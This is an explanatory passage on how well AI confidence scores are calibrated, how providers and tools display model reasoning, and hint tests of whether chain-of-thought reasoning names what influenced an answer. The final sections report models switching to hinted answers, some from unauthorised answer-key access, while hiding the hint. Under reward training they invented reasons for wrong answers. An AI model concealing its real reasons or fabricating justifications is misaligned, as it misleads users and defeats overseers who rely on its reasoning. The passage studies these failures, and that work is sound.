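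A model that gives nearly every proof a very low confidence will look well calibrated if nearly every proof fails. This may explain a result in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof challenges in theoretical computer science. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, compared with 10.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting. But a checking program accepted only about 2% of Opus 4.8's proofs, compared with 18% of Sol's. The figures don't show whether Opus 4.8 could distinguish its few accepted proofs from the rest.

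Plausibility scores can also rank cases usefully but be poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 0.5 would give. The estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these scores to decide what to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success. Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the selection,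 because a list of problems that look easy will include many whose difficulty the model underestimated.

The ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins. If cases scored 0.8 and cases scored 0.6 were both right 70% of the time, separate bins would give an ECE of 0.10. A single wide bin would have a mean score of 0.70 and be right 70% of the time, giving an ECE of zero. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score partly for this reason and partly because it is "proper", meaning that a model gets the best expected result by stating the probability it really assigns. But the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so testers usually report ECE and AUROC next to it.

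### How well calibrated current models are

Khaitan and colleagues recount that Guo and colleagues described overconfidence in neural networks in 2017. Studies of language models from 2022 to 2024 found that the models' stated confidence was informative but usually exceeded their accuracy.

The best models have since improved a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requiring a probability with every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, with ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086. One volunteer with internet access and one minute per question did about as well, with a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053. Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1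 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it.

A small gap between confidence and accuracy on one test is weak evidence of a small gap on the next task. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy when spotting AI-generated faces, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave the same model questions about financial documents. Its stated confidence was at least 90 for all 123 answers and averaged 98.5, but 83% were right, a gap of nearly 16 points. On the open conjectures, the gap for the Ultra version was 51 points.

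Anthropic's Fable 5 did better on the financial documents. When it gave a confidence of 90 or more, its confidence averaged 94.5 and its answers were right 95% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, these figures became 93.5 and 89%. But answers with a confidence in the 80s were right only about 65% of the time, with or without the irrelevant documents, so an 85 from this model deserved much less trust than a 95. The counts are small (46 answers in the 80s, from 41 questions asked repeatedly), and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which makes both models look more overconfident than they were.

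Calibration seems to be worse on questions with images. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 exam-style questions with pictures and found all eight overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.108, while the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. Models can also be underconfident. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their own scores on hidden tests. The estimates from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were 20 points too high on average, whereas those from the newer Opus 5 were usually more than 10 points too low.

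Medical results vary just as much. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), two versions of Llama answered about 95% of questions correctly, but one had an ECE of 0.123 and the other 0.039. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) found ECEs of about 0.03 for most of the small specialised models it tested, and much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy for the general models Gemma and Llama. *Aletheia* (2026), a decision-support system for clinics with few resources, had an ECE of 0.275 and was worst calibrated on critical conditions.

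A model's average calibration can also hide dangerous overconfidence in some types of cases. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was mildly underconfident overall. But for patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease and conflicting information that suggested depression, it was right in 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to establish the size of the problem, but they identify a type of case to test further. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration at all.

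### Correcting the scores

A developer with enough past cases can correct scores that are consistently too high. Histogram binning replaces each score with the frequency observed for it, so the hospital's 0.8 becomes 0.62 and its 0.6 becomes 0.58. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve from scores to frequencies. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a number *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the earlier probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 become 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, which lowers the stated certainty without changing the recommendation. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists all three methods as standard corrections.

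These repairs can't add information. Binning reduces the ECE on the hospital's 100 cases from 0.10 to zero, but the AUROC remains 0.52 because the same patients still have the higher score. The ECE of zero also overstates how well calibrated the new scores are, because the corrections came from the same cases. The hospital would have to check the new scores on other patients.

More elaborate methods exist for language models. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average ECE improvement of 40% on questions about medical images. Miao and Ungar used probes to estimate a model's accuracy from its internal state, then adjusted that state to move the model's stated confidence towards the estimate. This lowered the calibration error in every model they evaluated.

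Developers can also train for calibration directly. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

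y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 earns 0.20. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. Some proper penalties don't guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and states 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

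A model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way on questions that require combining several paragraphs, had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the ordinary reward. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so unlike recalibration, the training also improved discrimination. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. This is a large improvement, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still too much for a number that a doctor will take literally.

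A similar method rewards the model as if it were betting on its answers, so it loses most when it is wrong with high confidence. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this method to a diagnostic agent. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, most of the model's errors carried low confidence. That matters more than the ECE to a doctor who double-checks only the low-confidence cases.

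### New patients, small groups and one-off decisions

All of these corrections rely on past cases, and they fail when new cases differ. Suppose half the patients in a specialist clinic have a bowel disease, and a model's score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated there. The hospital then offers the model to family doctors, only 20% of whose patients have the disease. If the model scores sick and healthy patients just as before, a score of 0.8 now means a 50% chance of disease, although the screen looks the same. (In the clinic, the odds of disease at that score were 4 to 1. Among the family doctors' patients, the odds before scoring are a quarter of the clinic's, so the odds at that score fall to 1 to 1.) A new laboratory machine or an update to the model can have the same effect, so the hospital has to repeat the check after any such change.

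The mathematical guarantee of conformal prediction covers only the average across patients. Suppose the hospital sets its lists of options to contain the right answer 80% of the time. If 800 of its 1,000 patients have common conditions and their lists succeed 85% of the time, the overall rate will still be 80% even if the lists for the other 200 succeed only 60% of the time. A doctor treating one of those 200 patients would be wrong to rely on the 80% figure.

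The developer can set a separate cut-off for each group, but that requires enough past cases in each, and small groups are the most likely to need one. The lists' true success rate also depends on which past cases the hospital happened to draw, and the 80% is an average over all the sets it might have drawn. With 99 past cases, as in the earlier example, the true rate at one hospital could easily be anywhere from 72% to 87%. Like any calibration, the 80% figure also assumes that new patients resemble the old ones.

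For rare decisions, there may be too few cases to check a plausibility score against an observed success rate. Measuring a success rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 cases. A hospital that sees three patients a year with some disease would need more than 80 years to collect them. The problem is worse for an election crisis like the one simulated for officials in the study by Hughes and colleagues, because a real crisis of that kind happens once. If an option scored 0.8 fails, the failure is weak evidence against the score, because one in five such options should fail even if the scores are accurate.

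Analysts can pool decisions even when each one is unique. Every conjecture in the study by Khaitan and colleagues was unique, but together they clearly showed that the model was overconfident. Analysts must still choose which past decisions to pool. An official who reads "0.8" beside a proposed response to a cyberattack might compare it with the system's record on other cyberattacks, on elections or on all advice to government, and these records could give very different frequencies.

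### Ratings that move without new evidence

When there are no outcomes to check, ratings from people or another model may be the next best test, but they are easy to sway. In the October 2025 experiments by Palta and colleagues, one-sided arguments that added no evidence shifted both people's and models' ratings. Such arguments don't change how likely an answer is to be right, so a rating that was well calibrated before the shift can't be well calibrated after it.

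In their figures, ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones less well when arguments were shown. On questions about social situations, people who saw no argument rated right answers 1.76 points above wrong ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was 1.03 points with an argument in favour of each answer, 0.87 with an argument against and 0.97 with both. The gap also shrank on the general-knowledge questions and for both groups of models, whichever arguments were shown. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants, so the comparison for people is weaker. Even so, the consistent pattern suggests that a persuasive paragraph beside an answer makes it harder to tell good answers from bad ones.

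The arguments against an answer lowered people's ratings of it most when the answer was right, by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the others. Longer arguments had no more effect than short ones.

### Whether model raters reject weak ideas

Systems such as Nomad generate many hypotheses and depend on a model rater to discard the weak ones. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such raters with 6,749 scientists. Language models proposed hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers, and the scientists rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three models then rated the same hypotheses using the same instructions.

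The models' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists'. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, so discarding low-rated ideas would have removed very few. Explicitly encouraging extreme ratings increased their spread by only 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers also checked which hypothesis a model preferred in pairs that the same scientist had rated differently. On probability of being true, the best of the three raters agreed with the scientist 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

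These raters evidently don't reject the ideas that scientists reject, but some of those ideas may be true, since nobody had tested the hypotheses and the scientists preferred those that resembled their own work. The raters, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are also well behind the best current models. Training can at least partly correct the fault. After training on the scientists' ratings, a much smaller model agreed with them on probability in 67% of pairs, more than the 61% agreement between peer reviewers at scientific conferences. A developer who wants a rater to filter hypotheses should therefore train it on expert ratings from the relevant field and check how often it gives a low grade.

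### Calibration and causes

A calibration test uses only the scores and the outcomes. Two models that agree on every patient's score will therefore get the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC, even if one uses the blood results and the other uses the name of the referring clinic. Suppose 80% of the patients referred by one clinic turn out to need an urgent scan. A model that reads only the clinic's name and shows 0.8 for all of them is perfectly calibrated on those patients. But it would also show 0.8 for a healthy patient from that clinic, and a doctor who took the score as an assessment of the blood results would be misled.

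*Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) found a real case of this kind. Two small models had to tell people with depression from healthy people. When the prompt mentioned an MRI scan but supplied no imaging data, both models became more accurate and their ECE and Brier scores improved. Most of the ECE improvement seen with imaging data also appeared with the mention alone. The mention raised the probability of depression that the models assigned to patients and healthy people alike. A hospital that looked only at the calibration figures would have concluded that the scan was helping.

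## Displaying reasoning as chains, trees and summaries

Calibration figures don't show whether the assistant relied on the blood results or on the clinic's name, so a doctor may look to the displayed reasoning for the answer. But the five steps on the screen can differ a great deal from what the model wrote. Before it answers, the model may write several thousand words of reasoning, called the raw trace. The company that runs the model may replace the trace with a summary or withhold it. The hospital's software then splits the text it receives into steps, perhaps labels them, and displays them as a list or a tree. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six display formats and distinguishes the trace from the form in which users see it.

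### What providers show and withhold

By default, Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no readable reasoning. Developers can request a summary, written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. The developer also receives the full trace in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. The hospital would therefore hold a complete copy of the reasoning that nobody there could read. If Anthropic redacts a passage for safety reasons, the developer gets no readable text for it.

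When these models use tools, for example to search a patient's records, they may also write short progress notes for the user. Developers who have requested summaries of the reasoning get summaries of these notes too, and can't tell the two apart. A doctor could easily mistake a progress note for the reasoning behind the model's answer. Prompting the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer is not a reliable workaround, because the model may refuse.

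Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the encryption is meant to stop others from training their own models on Claude's reasoning, a practice known as distillation. Models trained this way could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The encryption also prevents hospital staff from comparing a summary with the trace behind it.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, similarly says that developers can't see the raw reasoning, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and get a summary only if they ask for one. In its example, where a model has to name the capital of France, the summary describes a plan to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." A reader can't tell whether the model dropped that plan or the summary exaggerated a passing remark. Summaries can also be missing when developers request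 them. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply calls this expected behaviour for the older model o3, particularly when a request includes tools.

Google also offers summaries on request and encrypts the rest, according to its *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. Google's Japanese guide, *Gemini の思考*, adds that some thoughts, such as images, may have no text summary. Google advises developers who get an unexpected response to read the summary to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". A summary can't guarantee this, because both the summary and the trace would have to be accurate.

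All three companies charge for the full reasoning. OpenAI and Google also report how many tokens it contained, so a developer can at least work out how much shorter the summary is. If the model used 10,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 200, the doctor reads a text one-fiftieth as long as the original.

Some models do provide their raw chain of thought. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's models return it in a separate field. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers models that anyone can download and run. These models expose their raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's hosted models don't.

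### Tree of thoughts in the Game of 24

So far the reasoning has been a single text. In a tree of thoughts, a program runs a search and calls the model many times. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, describe the procedure, which in its breadth-first form works as follows:

1. Propose: for each partial solution, the model suggests several next steps.
2. Score: the model rates each of the longer partial solutions that result.
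3. Keep the best: the program keeps the *b* highest-rated ones and drops the others.
4. Extend: the program repeats the process with the ones it kept, up to a fixed number of steps.

If Sₜ₋₁ is the set of partial solutions kept so far, G(s) the set of next steps that the model proposes for *s*, and V the rating, one round is

S′ₜ = { s followed by z : s in Sₜ₋₁, z in G(s) }

Sₜ = the *b* members of S′ₜ with the highest V

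In a depth-first form, the program follows the most promising partial solution until it reaches an answer or the rating falls too low. It then backtracks, returning to the previous step to try another continuation.

Yao and colleagues tested the breadth-first form on the Game of 24. The player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, and a program that keeps two partial solutions, an invented first round might look like this:

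| Proposed step | Numbers left | Model's rating | Program's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | keep |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe | keep |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | drop |

In the second round, the model could extend the top row with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. In the third, 4 × 6 = 24 completes the solution.

In the actual experiment, the model rated every candidate three times and the program kept five. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way in May 2023, and 45% when the program kept only one candidate. With an ordinary chain of thought it solved 4%. Extra attempts explain some of the improvement but probably not all of it, because when Yao and colleagues generated 100 chains per game and counted a success if any of them was right, GPT-4 still solved only 49%. About 60% of the single chains failed at the first step, for example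 by adding two numbers instead of subtracting them.

These results come from an earlier stage of the method. Anthropic says its current models try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths within their own reasoning text, so a model may now do something like a search without an outside program.

A logged search is far longer than the solution it finds. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that the Game of 24 search visited about 70 partial solutions per game and used four model calls for each, or about 280 calls per game. The solution has three steps. A screen that showed only those steps would look the same as a chain of thought, and the user would not learn how many alternatives the program had dropped.

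### A logged search and a reconstructed tree

A tree diagram can show a search that a program ran, or a second model can draw one afterwards from a single continuous text. The two diagrams may look the same to the user.

A diagram drawn from a search log reliably shows which branches the model proposed, how it rated them and which ones the program dropped. The ratings determined what happened next, because the program's code acts on them. But the log doesn't show why the model gave those ratings. Even if the model writes a short justification before rating a branch, that justification is another chain of thought, which may not reflect what produced the rating.

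A log can still help people find errors. If the model had rated 6, 9 and 13 "impossible", anyone could see the mistake, since (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. A diagram that leaves out part of the log can hide such mistakes. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) illustrates a tree-of-thoughts search on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the program used in the experiments proposed more steps and took more ratings than the illustration shows.

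A tree drawn from a finished reasoning trace can suggest a search that never took place. Suppose the hospital assistant's trace mentions a bowel tumour, moves on to coeliac disease (a gut disorder that can also cause weight loss and anaemia), and then returns to the tumour. A second model might turn this trace into a tree with two branches under "possible causes" and mark the tumour as the chosen diagnosis. The doctor would reasonably conclude that the system had assessed both diseases and rejected one, even though the first model wrote a single text and nothing scored or rejected either disease.

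The two kinds of tree also differ in what the model had as input for each branch. In the Game of 24, the model extends a partial solution from the numbers left in that branch, without the steps of the other branches. In a continuous text, the passage on coeliac disease is part of the input for everything after it, so a branch that looks discarded in the drawing may have affected the recommendation. Developers could prevent much of this confusion with a caption stating whether the tree comes from a program's log or from a model's reading of the text.

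### Hippo, a tree that users can edit

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a prototype that turns a model's continuous reasoning text into a tree that users can edit. DeepSeek-R1 writes the trace. GPT-4o marks the topics and subtopics that become the tree's boxes, and flags passages where the user's knowledge would help. If someone asks where to go for spring break and the trace reaches a question about the budget, Hippo pauses there until the user replies or skips the question. Users can also add, rewrite, regenerate or delete boxes. Hippo then replaces the original trace with the edited text, and the model writes its answer from that.

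Hippo's branches are topics rather than rival solutions. For example, "less crowded beaches" could sit below "beach destinations". Hippo also sometimes flags sentences by mistake. A neuroscientist using it for a question about memory found that it had paused at a sentence describing the model as "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism. GPT-4o had misclassified the model's own uncertainty as a question for the user.

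When a user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the boxes that GPT-4o has matched to it. These matches are based on similarity of meaning, whereas ContextCite measures influence by deleting text. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the matches don't indicate a causal connection inside the model. Users could easily think they do, because the highlighting looks just like a display of influence scores.

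Sixteen regular chatbot users worked through one everyday dilemma with Hippo and another with an editable plain-text trace. One dilemma was whether to step in when parents with cognitive decline can no longer manage their money but don't want help. Participants then rated nine statements from 1 to 7. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect.

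| Statement rated | Plain text | Hippo | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could control the steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| The layout made the logic easy to follow | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I could see myself using this | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
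| I obtained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| I read the response cautiously | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The ratings for control and layout are fairly convincing for such a small study. The result for confidence is weak, because one *p*-value of 0.049 among nine could well be chance. Even if confidence did increase, the study can't show whether the increase was justified, because the dilemmas have no right answers. Seven participants felt more cautious about Hippo's final answer and seven felt less cautious. One of them trusted the answer to match the feedback they had given. That is a poor reason for a doctor to trust a recommendation, since it can follow the doctor's edits and still be wrong.

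Participants rarely changed a box unless Hippo had asked them a question. A hospital can't assume doctors will correct a faulty step just because the software lets them.

### ReTrace, an overview of the original text

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) adds an overview to a reasoning trace without changing the text. The software splits a DeepSeek-R1 trace at every line break and numbers the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro then groups consecutive pieces, and labels and summarises each group. The labels come from a fixed scheme of four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. These phases divide into twelve subphases, such as "try alternative". The software uses the numbers to place the original lines under each summary, so a user who doubts a summary can open it and read what DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

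ReTrace draws the phases either as boxes or along a timeline. Felder and colleagues also tried a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, but dropped it after a trial with four experts. They note that reasoning traces "rarely have diverging paths", which is a good reason to doubt any tree that a model draws from a trace.

In the main study, 18 people each examined three traces, one as boxes, one as a timeline and one as raw text. The traces came from a maths problem, a question about a historical passage and a logic puzzle. People summarised the model's strategy better with either structured view (median score 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2) than with raw text (1.0). They found the timeline easiest to use, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the structured views.

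The largest measured improvement was in estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking. Participants' median error was 0.3 percentage points with the structured views and 14.6 with raw text. But ReTrace displays that share on the screen, so participants only had to read it off. The displayed share is also only as accurate as Gemini's labels.

With the boxes, 13 people correctly identified the step at which the model became confident, compared with 11 using raw text and 8 using the timeline. The structured views didn't save a significant amount of time or help people judge whether the answer was right. Of 18 people, 17 judged correctly with raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to reveal a benefit. One asked how many hair clips someone sold in total if they sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

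The views did show how repetitive the reasoning was. Checking or refinement made up about 65% of the steps for the hair-clip problem and 88% for the historical passage. Some participants trusted the answer less after seeing so many self-checks, while most of the others linked their trust to understanding the reasoning better. Neither reaction reliably indicates whether the answer is correct, because a model can check a wrong answer repeatedly and confirm it every time.

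### What each step can omit or invent

| Step from model to screen | What it can omit | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Doubts, dead ends, a brief mention of the real reason | A claim that isn't in the trace, or a tidier order of argument |
| Withholding or redaction | Whole passages | The impression that the remaining text is complete |
| Division into steps | A condition stated in an earlier step | Separate steps where the text makes one continuous argument |
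| Labelling | Anything that fits no category | A "correction" where nothing changed |
| Links to the answer | Influence from a passage with different wording | A connection between passages that merely resemble each other |
| Drawing | Order, or the relative length of passages | Branches that no program searched |

ReTrace's own illustration contains a wrong label. The model calculates that someone needs another $5 to buy a wallet, then repeats the calculation and gets $5 again. Gemini labelled the repetition "Correction". A user who read only the labels would think the model had made a mistake and fixed it.

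Layout can mislead even if all the text is accurate. Felder and colleagues point out that boxes of equal size may make every phase seem equally important. Their timeline corrects this by giving longer phases more space, but this makes a short, decisive step easy to overlook. If the hospital assistant spends forty lines checking the patient's age and one line deciding that a scan is urgent, the timeline will mostly show the age check.

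### Checking a summary against its trace

An evaluator can check a summary for invented content by splitting it into single claims and searching the trace for lines that support each one. To find omissions, the evaluator lists the important points in the trace, such as the findings used, the alternatives considered and any doubts, and looks for them in the summary. Writing this list before reading the summary keeps the summary from influencing what seems important.

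Suppose the hospital assistant's trace contains six such points: the patient's age, the weight loss, the low haemoglobin, the possibility of coeliac disease, a doubt about whether the haemoglobin value is recent, and a remark that this clinic's patients usually need scans. The summary reads: "The patient is 61, has lost weight, is anaemic and has no family history of cancer." The trace supports three of the summary's four claims (75%), but the one about family history is invented. The summary covers three of the trace's six points (50%). These scores are useful for comparing summaries, but the doctor needs to know what is missing, because the doubt about the haemoglobin value could change the decision.

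Developers can test for particular omissions by planting sentences in traces. They could add the remark about the clinic to copies of 100 traces, summarise each copy, and count how many summaries mention it, then repeat the test with a blood result. If 90 summaries mention the blood result but only 20 mention the remark, the summariser is removing the kind of reason that a doctor most needs to see. A language model could do the counting, but people should check a sample of its judgements.

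These tests compare the summary only with the trace, which may omit what influenced the answer. They also require access to the raw trace and the summariser. A hospital that runs an open model and writes its own summarising prompt has both. A hospital that uses Anthropic's current models has to rely on the company's statement that the summaries preserve the key ideas.

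## Whether displayed reasoning names what influenced the answer

Even a complete trace may leave out what decided the answer, such as the name of the referring clinic, and nobody can detect the omission by reading the trace. A tester therefore needs another way to know what influenced the answer, and the easiest is to add an influence to the input deliberately.

### The hint test

The tester asks a model a question and records the answer, then asks again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C. Cases in which the answer doesn't move to C drop out. In the remaining cases, the tester counts how often the reasoning mentions the cue:

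mention rate = (answers that moved to the cue, with reasoning that mentions it) / (answers that moved to the cue)

Suppose the hospital tries this on 100 past cases by adding a note to each letter that a senior consultant favours a routine scan. If 30 recommendations change to a routine scan and the reasoning mentions the consultant in 12 of them, the mention rate is 40%. In the other 18, a doctor would read a medical argument for a routine scan without learning that the note had prompted it. A few answers would change even without the note, because the software picks tokens partly at random, so a careful tester also runs each case twice without the note.

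The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one version, they arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not have recognised such a pattern, in which case its explanation shouldn't be expected to mention it. Most later tests state the hint openly.

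In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the test to two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others presented the answer as something the model had found through unauthorised access to the system and could choose whether to use. Across all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that omitted the hint were much longer on average than chains that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

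A further experiment rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right. In Anthropic's example, an exam question asks which of four things raises the risk of cancer, and the model writes a long argument for fish, the answer the hint points to.

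All these questions were multiple choice, and a model could answer them without any written reasoning. Anthropic points out that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on.

### Twelve open models, and a much higher rate

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. Every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer, so differences between hints can't come from some wrong answers being more tempting. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs with a hint in the text. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. For example, two 32-billion-parameter models had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

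DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' test. Barez and colleagues cite another study, by Chua and Evans, in which the rate was 59%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the graders used different criteria. Different grading criteria alone can account for a very large difference.

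### The grader can change the result

In studies of this size, a program usually decides what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. A search for telltale phrases found a mention in 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the texts the search had not flagged. The 69.7% above came from Claude Sonnet 4, which was told to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer or just a passing remark.

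| What the hint says | Cases | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

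With the professor hint, the search or the panel found an acknowledgement in 883 texts where Claude didn't, and Claude found one in 2 texts where they didn't. The models' ranking also depended on the grader. Qwen3.5-27B came first according to the search and panel, and seventh according to Claude.

A model might write "a professor thinks it's C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argue its way to C, even though it picked a different answer without the hint. A phrase search counts this as a mention of the hint, but a stricter grader may not, because the text presents C as the result of independent work. For a doctor, the mention has some value as a warning that the consultant's opinion was in the record. But the claim of independence is false reassurance, so the stricter count is the better measure of faithfulness.

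Published grading instructions differ just as much. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) has its grader look for any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) requires the reasoning to name the cue and state an intention to adapt the answer to it, and tells the grader to assume the worst when uncertain. When two models are scored in two such papers, the difference between their scores mostly reflects the difference between the graders.

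The hints that models mention most often also differ between studies. In Young's data, models acknowledged stolen answers more than any other hint. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), they acknowledged leaked answers in 1% to 3% of cases and a user's or authority's opinion in 17% to 47%. A hospital can't infer from either study how often its own assistant would mention a consultant's note.

It's also unclear whether displayed reasoning is more likely to mention an input that has a strong effect inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared mentions with internal effects in about 30 traces, measuring the effects by copying internal states between runs, and found a correlation of 0.006. The sample was tiny and the researchers had selected it for strong effects, so they rightly draw no conclusion from it.

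### Hints that stay in the thinking text

Most users never see the reasoning that these graders read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for keywords suggesting that the model had acknowledged the hint, in 10,506 cases where one of the 12 models had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint. Both texts contained a keyword in 32.4% of cases, only the thinking text in 55.4%, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. If the keywords reliably identify acknowledgements, a display limited to the final answer would have omitted more than half of them.

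Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their thinking text but not in their final answer. Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 19.6%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, although 93% of its thinking texts did. Models that followed the professor usually mentioned the professor in both the thinking text and the final answer. When they followed a stolen answer or their own supposed earlier choice, they mostly left it out of the final answer.

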